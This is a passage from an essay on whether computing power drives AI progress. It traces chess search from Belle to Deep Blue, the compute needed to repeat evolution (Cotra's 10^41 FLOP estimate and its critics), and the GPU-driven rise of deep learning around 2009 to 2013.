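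A typical chess position has 30 to 40 legal moves, so a search of *d* plies with 35 moves at each turn reaches 35^*d* final positions. Programs avoid most of this work with alpha-beta pruning. If one reply to a move captures the queen for nothing, the program can reject the move without examining the other replies. When the program happens to examine the best moves first, it needs to evaluate only about the square root of 35^*d* positions, so each extra ply multiplies the work by about 6 instead of 35.

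| Depth in plies | Positions at 35 per ply | Positions at 6 per ply |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 million | 1,300 |
| 8 | 2.3 × 10^12 | 1.7 million |
| 12 | 3.4 × 10^18 | 2.2 billion |

Searching one ply deeper therefore requires a machine about six times as fast, and searching four plies deeper requires one about a thousand times as fast.

In a deep search, the idea of alpha-beta pruning saves more computation than any hardware of the period could have supplied. Another idea, quiescence search, lets the program follow a series of captures to its end before scoring the position. Hsu cites an early measurement in which this was worth as much as four extra plies but only doubled or quadrupled the number of positions, which on his figures is a saving of at least 250-fold. Compute could drive progress in chess only because people had already found ways to use it efficiently. But a program named Chess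 4.5 already used both ideas by the late 1970s, and Hsu called all later chess machines "clones of Chess 4.5" in one way or another.

### Belle

Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Laboratories, built the chess machine Belle from special-purpose circuits that generated and scored positions. In 1980 Belle won the world computer chess championship in a playoff against Chaos, one of the last strong programs that examined only the moves they rated as promising, much as people do. *Computer Chess and Search* treats Belle's win as perhaps the best evidence yet that deeper search more than makes up for an apparent lack of knowledge, and adds that AI researchers were slow to accept the idea.

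Thompson then tested the idea directly by having Belle play twenty-game matches against copies of itself that searched one ply deeper. Everything else stayed the same, so any difference in strength came from the extra search. He measured strength with Elo ratings, in which a player rated *D* points above an opponent expects to score 1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400)) of the points. A lead of 200 points means a score of about 76 per cent. The three-ply version scored 4 points out of 20 against the four-ply version, which puts it about 240 rating points behind.

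Each extra ply added an average of 246 points over depths from three to eight plies. Thompson and his colleague Joe Condon ran a larger experiment of 300 games, in which the average was 217. If each extra ply requires six times as much computation, these figures imply a gain of 84 to 95 points per doubling of compute.

Twenty games are too few to measure such differences well. The computer scientist Ernst Heinz summarised the experiments in the newsgroup discussion Arsenault's *Suggested chess experiment* (1999) and calculated that reliably estimating a 70-point difference takes about 500 games. He considered neither of Thompson's results statistically significant. But other programmers found much the same pattern. In 1994 Peter Mysliwietz ran the program Zugzwang on more and more processors and measured an average gain of 109 points per doubling over nine doublings. Most of his matches had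 a statistically clear winner.

The gains from deeper search eventually shrink. In *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, Heinz (2000) used a stronger program, Fritz 6, and 17,150 games at depths of 5 to 12 plies. As depth increased, the version that searched one ply deeper won less often and drew more often. This is expected if perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts believe. Even before the gains shrink, a steady gain per doubling means that each further hundred rating points requires about twice as much computation as the last.

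Hans Berliner and colleagues compared compute with knowledge in 1990. They made a weaker version of their chess program Hitech, called Lotech, by removing its knowledge of king safety and other specific matters. When both searched four plies, Hitech scored 12 points out of 16. When Lotech searched five plies against Hitech's four, each scored 8, so one extra ply, or about six times as much computation, made up for the missing knowledge. The extra ply nearly made up for it again when Lotech searched six plies against Hitech's five and scored 6.5. The matches were short, but few experiments of the period measured so directly how much computation could replace specific knowledge.

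### Deep Blue

Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed the chips for Deep Blue, began by asking what would happen if a machine like Belle ran about a thousand times faster, which is close to asking what more computing power can do when the ideas stay fixed. Regan recalls in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* that Berliner's team did not expect deeper search to produce a world champion in the foreseeable future unless the program also knew more about chess. But Hsu's team predicted that a basic search of 14 or 15 plies would reach a rating of 3400, far above any human player.

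A computer first beat a grandmaster in 1977, in a game with five minutes for each player. Hsu's Deep Thought played at grandmaster level under normal time limits in 1988. In May 1997 its successor, Deep Blue, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5. Deep Blue had 480 chess chips and examined about 200 million positions a second. Its ordinary search reached about 12 plies, although it followed some forcing lines to about 40. A general-purpose computer would need up to 40,000 instructions for each position, so Hsu estimated the machine's speed at about 8 × 10^12 operations a second. IBM's *Deep Blue* attributes the machine's skill to "brute force computing power" but gives a speed of only 1.1 × 10^10 FLOP/s, presumably because it leaves out the chess chips.

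Results against people are a rough guide because the matches were so short. Regan instead rated each player by comparing the moves with those that a strong later program preferred:

| Year | Machine and event | Rating by quality of moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Chess 4.7, match with David Levy | 2120 ± 490 |
| 1983 | Belle, US Open | 2180 ± 300 |
| 1986 | Cray Blitz, world computer championship | 2605 ± 315 |
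| 1988 | Deep Thought, Long Beach | 2780 ± 230 |
| 1996 | Deep Blue, match with Kasparov | 2915 ± 200 |
| 1997 | Deep Blue, match with Kasparov | 2850 ± 190 |

Belle examined about 160,000 positions a second, so Deep Blue was about 1,250 times faster, or a little over ten doublings. Thompson's experiments suggest that this should have added roughly 860 to 980 points. The gain in the table is 670, or about 65 points per doubling, though the margins of error are wide. The gain may be smaller than expected because matches between copies of one program exaggerate the value of depth, or because the returns were already shrinking.

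Some of the 670 points must also have come from knowledge. Kasparov had beaten Deep Blue in 1996 by finding its weaknesses and winning the last two games, and Hsu concluded that "computation speed alone apparently didn't suffice". For the rematch, his team prioritized chess knowledge over speed. They built more chess knowledge into the chips, and between games they adjusted the weight given to different features. Yet the table shows no improvement in the quality of the machine's moves from 1996 to 1997, so it is hard to say how much this work contributed.

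The self-play matches give much cleaner evidence than the victory over Kasparov, because only the amount of search changed. They show that compute drove gains in chess strength, at least over the range that programmers could test. Better methods became more important later. Regan reports a match in which a 2014 program on a smartphone trounced a program ten years older running on hardware fifty times as fast.

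### Fruit-fly races

McCarthy had wanted a different kind of chess program. In 1968 he and others bet Levy that a computer would beat Levy at chess within ten years, and Levy won, according to *Chess and Informatics*. By 2007 computers had beaten far stronger players, but McCarthy was still disappointed. He liked the Russian researcher Alexander Kronrod's remark that chess was the *Drosophila* of AI, a reference to the fruit fly that geneticists use to study inheritance. But he complained that competition and commerce had taken over computer chess, as if geneticists after 1910 had organised fruit-fly races and concentrated on breeding the winners.

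Chess was McCarthy's main example of programs using computation in place of understanding. People divide a position into parts, analyse each one and then consider how they affect each other. Programs treated the position as a whole and compensated by doing thousands or even millions of times as much computation. McCarthy expected that once researchers understood the human mechanisms better, they could write equally strong programs that computed far less.

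Programs that compute less did appear, but not in the way he expected. In 2017 researchers at DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, introduced AlphaZero, which judged positions with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers that training adjusts. AlphaZero beat Stockfish, the leading conventional program, while examining about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's roughly 60 million. But it had first trained for nine hours on games against itself, using 5,000 specialised chips to generate them.

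Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind removed the search altogether in 2024. They had Stockfish score about 15 billion possible moves, at a twentieth of a second each, and trained a network to predict the scores. The network evaluates each legal move once, without looking ahead to the replies. It reached a rating of about 2900 in fast online games against people, on a scale that runs higher than the tournament scale. By a rough count, it needs about 10^12 operations to choose a move, while Deep Blue used more than 10^15.

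McCarthy was therefore right that strong chess does not require Deep Blue's enormous search. But the network needed less computation during a game because a great deal had been done beforehand. Scoring the 15 billion moves alone would have taken a single processor about 24 years. The researchers achieved this without having to understand how a person divides up a position, and they cannot fully explain how the network judges one.

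### From chess to general ability

Chess disproves one strong form of the view that compute only enables progress. This is the idea, which the founders of AI mostly assumed, that a machine can do only what a person has first worked out how to do. Thompson computed the perfect move for every position with a king and queen against a king and rook. Experts had believed that the rook must stay near its king, but the tables showed that it could often move away and hold out for up to 31 moves, a defence that no one had known or taught to Belle. In 1978 Thompson challenged the grandmaster Walter Browne to win against Belle's perfect defence within the 50 moves that the rules allow. Browne failed at his first attempt, but after much study he succeeded on the fiftieth move.

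It is much harder to get from chess to strong AI. A chess program has the exact rules, so it can work out the consequences of any sequence of moves without making them, and the rules determine who has won. There is no exact model of what will happen when a machine tries to comfort a friend or run a business, and no agreed way to score the result. Extra compute made Belle and its successors better at chess because search could use it to find better moves. In 1997 nobody knew of a method that would do the same for general ability, and Deep Blue was not evidence either way about whether one existed.

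The method did not transfer well even to Go, another board game. *ComputerChess History* proposed Go as the next test problem for AI research because it did not seem to yield to search. A Go position offers some 250 legal moves, so each extra ply multiplies the computation by about sixteen even with ideal pruning, and counting pieces is a poor guide to who is winning. Ten years after Deep Blue's victory, McCarthy still described Go programs as "very bad players", despite considerable effort and much faster computers. A program first beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, after DeepMind combined search with neural networks that learned to evaluate positions.

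## Evolutionary search as a substitute for understanding, 1950 to 2020

An evolutionary search program varies candidate designs, tests them and keeps the best. The designs may be electronic circuits, robots or other programs. People who think that compute only enables progress usually consider evolutionary search the most likely exception. Natural selection produced human intelligence without anyone understanding how intelligence works, so a large enough computation of the same kind might produce it again.

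In 1950, Turing proposed writing a program modelled on a child's mind and then educating it. He did not expect anyone to find a good child machine at the first attempt, so an experimenter would have to build one, see how well it learned, and then try another. He compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to that structure as mutations, and the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection.

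Turing hoped that this search would be quicker than evolution. He thought survival of the fittest was a slow way to measure an advantage, and that an intelligent experimenter should be able to speed it up. An experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can also think of a change that might fix it, instead of waiting for a lucky mutation. But both ways of saving time depend on a person who partly understands the machine. Without that person, the search needs only computation, but Turing's reasons for expecting it to be faster than evolution no longer apply.

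### How the search works

A typical evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of random candidates, each described by a string of symbols that serves as its genes. It then repeats four steps:

1. Build or simulate the design that each string describes.
2. Score each design with a test, called the fitness function.
3. Discard the designs with the lowest scores.
4. Refill the population with altered copies of the rest. Mutation changes some symbols at random, and crossover joins part of one string to part of another.

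A search with *N* candidates, *G* generations and *c* operations per test needs about *N* × *G* × *c* operations in total. Testing a thousand candidates for a thousand generations at 10^9 operations per test takes 10^15 operations, which a machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s finishes in a second. If each test takes 10^15 operations, the same search needs 10^21 operations and lasts almost 12 days on that machine. Copying and altering the strings takes very little computation, so testing accounts for most of the total.

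The scores also determine whether the search does any better than guessing. Suppose a panel of 100 switches has one correct setting. Someone who guesses whole panels at random will need about 2^100 tries on average, or roughly 10^30. But if the score is the number of correct switches, a program can flip one randomly chosen switch at a time and keep each change that raises the score. If half the switches are right at the start, it needs only about 450 tests on average. It needs so few because the score rises with each switch it corrects. If the test revealed only whether the entire panel was correct, the program couldn't tell which flips helped, and the search would be no better than guessing.

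Evolutionary search can replace understanding only where small changes to the current designs make them slightly better and raise their scores. If no such changes exist, extra computing power does not create them.

### Early experiments

In *A Learning Machine* (1958), Richard Friedberg described an attempt at IBM to make a computer write its own programs. He simulated a very simple computer whose programs had 64 instructions of 14 bits each, which allows about 10^270 different programs. A learning routine changed instructions at random and recorded how each one fared, so that it could replace those with poor records. It worked on one program at a time rather than on a population of programs. The tasks were tiny, such as copying a bit from one place to another.

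Marvin Minsky, who co-wrote the Dartmouth proposal, reviewed the results in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961). He wrote that the machine had solved some extremely simple problems but had taken about a thousand times as long as pure chance would have. Later changes by Friedberg and his colleagues only brought its performance close to chance. Minsky thought that changing one instruction at a time was too small a step, because most such changes left the score the same. A program one instruction short of working usually fails as badly as a random one. A faster computer would have helped random guessing more than it helped Friedberg's method.

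Karl Sims chose a problem that allowed much more gradual improvement. In *Evolving Virtual Creatures* (1994), he evolved animals made of jointed blocks, together with the networks that controlled their joints, in a physics simulation. A creature that moves slightly further than its rivals scores slightly higher, so evolution can start from almost any movement. Sims's genetic description could also repeat a part, so one mutation might add a row of limbs. He reported that evolving a population of 300 creatures for 100 generations took about three hours on a 32-processor Connection Machine. That is up to 30,000 tests, each taking roughly 12 seconds of one processor's time.

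The creatures swam, crawled, hopped and followed a light, with bodies and movements that Sims had not designed. This is evidence that computation can replace some design work. However, Dan Lessin and colleagues, in *Open-Ended Behavioral Complexity for Evolved Virtual Creatures* (2013), found that in the 19 years since Sims's paper, the behaviour of such creatures had not clearly become more complex than light-following. Computers had become enormously faster in that time. Compute had therefore driven progress as far as swimming and following a light, but a lack of something else prevented further progress.

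In 1996, Adrian Thompson at the University of Sussex avoided simulation by evolving a circuit on a real chip. The circuit had to tell a low tone from a high one. With 50 candidates and about 5,000 generations, the search needed about 250,000 tests for this one small task. Each test took 5 seconds, so the testing took about two weeks. The final circuit worked, but Thompson could not fully explain how, since it relied on physical quirks of that particular chip.

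### An artificial brain and Koza's table

Hugo de Garis tried to evolve neural networks on a large scale in the 1990s at ATR, a research institute in Kyoto. His CAM-Brain Machine used reprogrammable chips to grow and test small networks in hardware. A person would specify what a module of about 1,000 neurons should do, and de Garis expected the machine to evolve that module in about a second. He planned to join some 64,000 modules into a brain of up to 75 million neurons, which would control a robot kitten.

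At one second per module, the machine could evolve them all in 18 hours. But people would still have to decide what each module should do, write a test for it and work out how to connect it to the others. Even at only an hour per module, that work would take one person about 32 years full-time. De Garis never completed the kitten's brain, and the Brussels laboratory where he continued the project went bankrupt in 2001. The bankruptcy is not evidence against evolutionary search. The problem with the plan was that faster hardware would barely have reduced the human work, just as faster processors had not helped engineers write the rules of expert systems.

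John Koza, a computer scientist at Stanford, presented the best case for compute as a driver. He worked on genetic programming, which evolves computer programs or the instructions for building a circuit. In *Human-Competitive Results Produced by Genetic Programming* (2010), he set his group's results beside the computers that had produced them:

| Computer | Years | Computing power (first machine = 1) | Main results |
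|---|---|---|---|
| One Lisp workstation | 1987–1994 | 1 | Toy problems |
| 64 transputers | 1994–1997 | 9 | Two results that matched human work |
| 64-processor Parsytec | 1995–2000 | 204 | Many such results, including inventions patented in the 20th century |
| 70 Alpha processors | 1999–2001 | 1,481 | Circuits with their physical layout |
| 1,000 Pentium II processors | 2000–2002 | 13,900 | Six inventions patented after 2000 |
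| The same, in four-week runs | 2002 | about 130,000 | Two new patentable inventions |

Koza inferred that more computing power had brought better results at each stage. The results become more impressive down the table, but they are not measured on a common scale, and his methods improved over the same 15 years. For example, he added ways to evolve reusable subroutines and to grow a circuit from a simple starting one. The table therefore does not show what the methods of 1987 would have achieved on the computers of 2002, which is the comparison needed to separate the effect of computing power from that of better methods.

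### Yampolskiy's objection

In *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* (2018), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy asked why programmers still write software by hand. He found a "complete absence of success in evolving nontrivial software from scratch" without human help. He argued that most improvements came from using more compute to search more of the solution space, much as one would expect from random search. He thought the results that supposedly matched human work were only optimisations. Mind Matters' *Can Computers Evolve to Program Themselves Without Programmers?* quotes the paper at length, but its own commentary goes further and questions Darwinian theory.

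The comparison with random search seems too harsh. With 130,000 times as much computing power, a random search can try 130,000 times as many designs. That is a factor of about 2^17, enough to cover only 17 more yes-or-no choices in each design. An electronic circuit with a few dozen parts involves far more choices, so random search on Koza's later machines could hardly have got from toy problems to patented circuits. Koza also compared the two methods directly in his 1992 book *Genetic Programming* and found that evolution needed far fewer attempts than random generation on the harder of his small logic problems.

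Evolution could not have worked by random search either. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom 2012) cites a very rough estimate from a 2004 book by the computer scientist Eric Baum that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have ever lived. There are about 10^40 possible sequences of 66 DNA letters, so even 10^40 random guesses would be only about enough to find one particular sequence of that length, and genomes run to millions or billions of letters.

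Yampolskiy's point about software is much harder to answer. Evolutionary search had not produced a web browser or an operating system by 2018, despite six decades of attempts and an enormous rise in computing power. He thought useful programs might be too isolated from one another for small improvements to lead from one to the next. This would also explain Friedberg's results and why Koza did so well with circuits. Changing the value of a single part in an electronic filter usually changes its output, and therefore its score, only a little, whereas deleting a line from a computer program often stops it working altogether.

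Circuits also suited evolutionary search because engineers already had accurate simulators for them. Accuracy matters because an evolutionary algorithm optimises whatever the test measures, including the test's mistakes. Sims warned that evolving creatures would inevitably exploit any bug that supplied free energy. He also had to let his walkers settle on the ground before he measured their speed, since otherwise they could score well by falling over. Nobody has a comparable simulator for teaching a class or settling a quarrel, and an error in one would be much harder to notice than a creature falling over.

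Testing in the real world removes the errors but brings back the delay. Shulman and Bostrom considered evolving physical robots and concluded that repeating the important steps might take millions of years.

### How much computation evolution used

These experiments might still be misleading if all the searches were far too small. Shulman and Bostrom therefore separated two arguments that people tend to confuse. The first, Moravec's, is that engineers can probably achieve by some method what blind evolution did. The second is that engineers will soon have enough computing power to match evolution's search. Only the second makes computing power the driver of progress, because the first still depends on engineers having the ideas.

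To estimate the size of that search, Shulman and Bostrom counted neurons. They assumed that each of the roughly 10^19 insects alive at any time has 10^5 neurons, like a fruit fly, for a total of 10^24. They multiplied by ten to cover other animals and reached 10^25. Early humans added little to this, since there were fewer than 10^7 of them with fewer than 10^11 neurons each, or fewer than 10^18 in total. A simple model of a neuron needs about 1,000 FLOP/s. Modeling whole groups of neurons can cut this by a factor of 100 to 1,000, while a very detailed model of a single neuron needs about 10^10 FLOP/s.

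The two then estimated that a computer would need to run at 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s to simulate a billion years of this activity in one year. The upper figure is right, because 10^25 neurons × 10^10 FLOP/s × 10^9 = 10^44. The lower one seems to be a mistake, because even 1 FLOP/s per neuron gives 10^34. Bostrom repeated the published range in *Superintelligence* (2014).

These figures are speeds that the computer would have to sustain for a year. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so the total computation would be between 3 × 10^41 and 3 × 10^51 FLOP, using the corrected lower figure. The fastest supercomputer of the time reached 10^16 FLOP/s, 18 orders of magnitude below the corrected lower figure for speed. Shulman and Bostrom noted that ordinary computers had recently taken about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful, a rate that would give about 15 orders of magnitude in a century.

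Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the best-known later estimate. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, tried to predict when developers could afford to train "transformative AI", software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. One of her six reference points was the computation in all animal brains since the first neurons. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes her calculation, which has three inputs:

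- Neurons appeared about 6 × 10^8 years ago, or roughly 10^16 seconds.
- On average about 10^21 animals were alive at a time.
- The average animal was about as simple as a nematode worm and performed about 10^4 FLOP/s.

Multiplying them gives 10^16 × 10^21 × 10^4 = 10^41 FLOP. Elsewhere in the passage, Cotra mentions a span of about a billion years, which would change the result by less than a factor of two. The result is also close to the corrected lower figure from Shulman and Bostrom. This agreement is only limited evidence for either estimate, because both depend on rough counts of tiny animals and on a model of their neurons that takes very little compute. The best-studied nematode species has 302 neurons, so Cotra's figure of 10^4 FLOP/s per animal allows only about 33 FLOP/s per neuron.

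Cotra treated 10^41 FLOP as close to an upper limit, since human designers should be able to search at least as efficiently as natural selection. She gave this estimate a weight of 10 per cent in her forecast. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collected criticisms of the figure and found alternatives from 2 × 10^40 to 10^60 FLOP. The highest is an estimate for simulating every molecule on Earth.

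Ahuja and Schmidt's own lowest estimates convert the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun into computation at the efficiency of a human body or brain. They look much too low for this method. The Earth receives about 5 × 10^33 joules over a billion years, and a brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts gets 5 × 10^13 FLOP from each joule. The total should therefore be above 10^47 FLOP, rather than the 6 × 10^40 FLOP they give, unless one counts only a tiny part of the sunlight.

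### The cost of a world

Sempere objected that Cotra had counted the computation needed to simulate brains but not their surroundings. A neuron's activity depends on what the animal sees and touches, so a simulation of evolution must also simulate the environment. He did not know how detailed the environment would have to be, and gave two examples with very different requirements. The computer game Minecraft needs about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, while a full model of the planet might need more computing power than any existing supercomputer has.

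A single Minecraft world running for 10^16 seconds would add 5 × 10^27 FLOP, which is negligible compared with Cotra's estimate of 10^41. But one such world could not hold 10^21 worms, and giving each worm its own world would bring the total to about 5 × 10^48 FLOP, fifty million times Cotra's figure. Using as much computation for the environment as for the brains would only double her total. It would allow 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s for every square metre of the Earth's surface, or one Minecraft world for every 25 square metres. Nobody knows whether that would be enough for intelligence to evolve.

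Shulman and Bostrom expected an artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning and problem-solving to be a better training ground than a close copy of nature. They may well be right, but someone would have to invent an environment that rewards general intelligence instead of skill at a few puzzles.

In *What would be the energy cost of artificially evolving human-equivalent AI?* (Robohub, 2014), the roboticist Alan Winfield estimated that simulating and testing one candidate with a brain as complex as a person's would take about 10^17 joules. He then multiplied by a million to account for the population, the generations, the other species that must evolve alongside, and the runs that fail. The result, 10^23 joules, is about 200 years of the world's energy use at the 2010 rate.

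Winfield rightly called the factor of a million very optimistic. Sims used up to 30,000 tests to evolve a creature that could crawl, so a factor of a million allows only about 33 runs of that size. Winfield's estimate is a good reason to doubt that anyone could have done this in 2014, but it is not a permanent limit, because computers have kept getting more efficient and the energy for each test should fall.

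### From today's training runs to 10^41

Suppose that the largest training run uses 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is plausible for 2025, and that the largest run grows fivefold every year. Reaching 10^41 requires an increase of 2 × 10^14. The time is log(2 × 10^14) / log(5) = 14.3 / 0.70, or about 20 years. Since growth at a constant rate multiplies the total every year, even huge errors in the target add surprisingly little time:

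| Target | Operations | Years at fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's estimate | 10^41 | 20 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, cheapest neurons, corrected | 3 × 10^41 | 21 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, most detailed neurons | 3 × 10^51 | 35 |
| Every molecule on Earth | 10^60 | 48 |

The weak point is the assumption that such growth can continue. Developers have made their runs larger partly by spending more, and they would run out of money long before 10^41. Suppose that the first run costs $500 million and that a dollar buys twice as much computation every two years. After 20 years, a dollar would buy about 1,200 times as much computation, but spending would still have to grow by a factor of about 1.7 × 10^11. The final run would cost some $8 × 10^19, roughly 800,000 times the world's annual economic output. If spending stayed constant, computation per dollar would have to double about 47 times,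 which would take 95 years. Repeating evolution therefore depends on finding a much cheaper way to do it.

### Whether evolution was lucky

All these estimates assume that a search as large as the Earth's would usually succeed. But people could only find themselves on a planet where it had succeeded. Shulman and Bostrom compared two possibilities. In one, small improvements lead smoothly from the simplest nervous systems to human intelligence, and most planets with life eventually produce it. In the other, good designs are so rare that only one planet with life in 10^1000 produces it. In both cases, every civilisation would look back on a successful history. This is an observation selection effect, in which observers exist only where a particular outcome occurred, so they cannot infer from seeing it how likely it was.

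If luck played that large a part, a search using 10^41 FLOP would be very unlikely to succeed. Ahuja and Schmidt report an estimate by the researcher Ege Erdil that selection effects could raise the requirement by up to six orders of magnitude, to 10^47 FLOP. If compute grows fivefold a year, that adds about nine years. If evolution succeeds on only one planet in 10^1000, the search would be infeasible.

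Philosophers disagree about how to reason in this situation. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, a person should reason as if they had been picked at random from all the observers who actually exist. The mere fact that humans evolved would then favour neither possibility. The *self-indication assumption* adds that a person's own existence favours theories with more observers. This makes smooth evolution overwhelmingly likely, since it would produce 10^1000 times as many civilisations.

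In an extreme example from Shulman and Bostrom, someone who accepts the self-indication assumption should be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent on the smooth history, even if all the other evidence favoured the lucky one by a trillion trillion to one. Many people will take this as a reason to reject the assumption. It settles a question about biology with almost no evidence from animals, and similar reasoning makes it certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers, as long as there was any chance of that to begin with.

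Evidence from other animals is more useful because any civilisation will find intelligence among its own ancestors, but not necessarily in other lineages. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Crows and elephants, whose lines separated from the human one about 300 million and 100 million years ago, also became impressively clever. So getting from primitive nervous systems to tool use probably did not require extraordinary luck.

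This convergent evolution, in which separate lines arrive at similar abilities, does not establish how hard the earliest and last steps toward human-level intelligence were. All these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, and neurons may have been extremely hard to evolve. No other living line has reached human-level intelligence, perhaps because humans took over the niche and drove competitors to extinction, or perhaps because the last step was very difficult. An octopus's brain might be as hard to extend to general intelligence as Deep Blue was.

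The timing of evolution is also evidence about how many hard steps intelligence required. If there were *n* such steps in order, each of which would usually take longer than a planet remains habitable, the chance of completing them all by time *t* is roughly proportional to *t*^*n*. Intelligence appeared on Earth after about 80 per cent of its habitable period, so about 0.8^*n* of the planets that develop intelligence should do so this early. That is 21 per cent for seven hard steps, as Robin Hanson calculated in 1998, and about 2 in 10 billion for a hundred.

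So there were probably only a few hard steps, and at most one is likely to have occurred in the six million years since the human line split from that of chimpanzees. This rules out a history in which luck sped up evolution throughout, but it doesn't limit how unlikely each hard step was, and even one could be improbable enough to make a simulation fail. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the selection effect weakens the evolutionary argument without destroying it, which seems fair. Their case is strongest for the period after the first nervous systems, and engineers who start with artificial neurons can skip the earlier period.

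### What people still supply

Engineers could take many other shortcuts. Computers run on electricity, so nobody has to evolve the chemistry that powers a cell. Much of natural selection acted on traits other than intelligence, such as resistance to parasites, and it often worked against intelligence because a large brain uses a lot of energy and matures slowly. Evolution also kept producing mutations that had always been fatal. Engineers could select for intelligence alone, using a series of gradually harder tests.

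Shulman and Bostrom thought these shortcuts might save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and saw no good way to choose between the figures. Reducing Cotra's estimate by 5 orders of magnitude leaves 10^36 FLOP, which is two billion times as much as a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Reducing it by 25 leaves 10^16 FLOP, which a good graphics card can do in under two minutes. This range is too wide to support a forecast.

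Each shortcut also requires someone to know what can safely be left out. *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* (Hannun, 2021) lists three parts of an evolutionary algorithm that people normally fix in advance: how the genes describe a design, how the test scores it, and how candidates reproduce. The experiments depended heavily on these choices. Sims's genes could repeat a limb, and his test gave some credit for a wriggle. Friedberg's instructions and pass-or-fail tasks gave his search almost no partial progress to build on.

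Hannun nevertheless wanted more research on evolution, since far more computation went into producing the human genome than into educating any one person. He conceded that evolutionary algorithms had brought only limited improvements to machine learning, and that researchers still mostly designed their networks by hand or with simpler kinds of search. He proposed letting the genes, the test and the method of reproduction evolve as well, to remove some of the human choices that may be holding the search back. But he expected that a program with fewer built-in assumptions would waste more of its computation on uninteresting behaviour, and that people might struggle to recognise intelligence if it appeared.

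Evolutionary search is therefore only a partial exception. Once people have chosen a good representation, a reliable test and a suitable environment, extra computation can produce designs that none of them would have thought of. Engineers already knew how to make these choices for circuits, but for general intelligence they would have to discover how, or else run a search large enough to succeed without them, as evolution on Earth did.

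## Deep learning and scaling laws, 2009 to 2026

Training a neural network resembles evolution in that both find good designs through many small improvements, but training needs far fewer trials. An evolutionary algorithm has to try a change to find out whether it helps. Backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized in 1986, calculates from one test how a slight change in each of the network's parameters (its adjustable numbers) would affect its error. The program then changes all the parameters at once.

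In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Laboratories used backpropagation to train a convolutional network to read handwritten digits. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position in an image, so it can recognise a shape wherever it appears. Deep learning, the use of networks with many layers, began to beat other methods of image recognition only around 2012, when backpropagation and convolutional networks were both more than twenty years old.

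### Old ideas on new chips

Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. Graphics processors (GPUs), originally designed for video game graphics, can do hundreds of multiplications at once. In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (2009), Raina, Madhavan and Ng wrote that slow training forced researchers to use small networks or few examples. Their GPU program trained large networks up to 70 times faster than an ordinary dual-core processor, and it cut the time for a network of 100 million parameters from several weeks to about a day. Researchers could now find out within about a day that an idea was bad, which is the benefit Moravec had expected in 1976 from faster computers.

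In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, at the University of Toronto, entered a convolutional network called AlexNet in a contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Each program made five guesses per photograph, and AlexNet's missed the right category 15.3 per cent of the time, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. The team trained the network's 60 million parameters on 1.2 million labelled photographs in five to six days, using two consumer gaming GPUs.

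OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* counts the operations needed to train AlexNet. Training passed each of the 1.2 million images through the network 90 times. Each pass took 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps, or 1.5 billion FLOP, and updating the network afterward tripled that. The total is about 5 × 10^17 FLOP. The CM-5, a 1993 supercomputer, could have done the arithmetic in about three months at its full speed of 6 × 10^10 FLOP/s.

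McCarthy could have taken this as support for his view that existing computers were fast enough. But nobody in 1993 had the labelled photographs, and nobody would have given the world's fastest computer to one untested design for three months, let alone to the dozens of failed designs that come before a good one. AlexNet also used new methods, including a simpler artificial neuron that made training several times faster. Because compute, data and methods changed together, AlexNet's victory doesn't show how much each contributed.

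### Sixteen thousand cores or twelve GPUs

Google was meanwhile training a much larger network on ordinary processors. Le, Ranzato and colleagues described it in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2011). The network had a billion parameters and trained for three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores in total, using 10 million unlabelled frames from YouTube videos. One of its artificial neurons could tell faces from other images with 81.7 per cent accuracy, where answering "no face" every time would score 64.8 per cent. Other neurons responded to cats and human bodies.

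When the team removed the frames that contained faces and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 72.5 per cent, about the same as a simple filter's, so compute could not make up for the missing data.

Two years later, Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013), in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, repeated the result on three machines with four GPUs each. The Register (2013) put the cost of Google's equipment at about $1 million and the replacement at around $20,000. GPUs account for only part of the saving. A GPU could calculate its corrections to the neural network in milliseconds, but sending them to another machine over an ordinary office network would have taken at least eight seconds, so the team installed much faster links. Their first GPU program ran at less than a third of the chip's full speed. They rearranged the neural network so that whole blocks of neurons took input from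 the same patch of the image. This turned the work into the dense matrix multiplications that GPUs do best, and the program ran two to three times faster.

Coates and colleagues then used 16 machines to train a network six times as large on the same images. It did worse at all three tasks:

| Object | Guessing | 1.8 billion parameters | 11.2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 64.7% | 88.2% | 86.5% |
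| Upper bodies | 64.7% | 80.2% | 74.5% |
| Cats | 64.7% | 73.0% | 69.4% |

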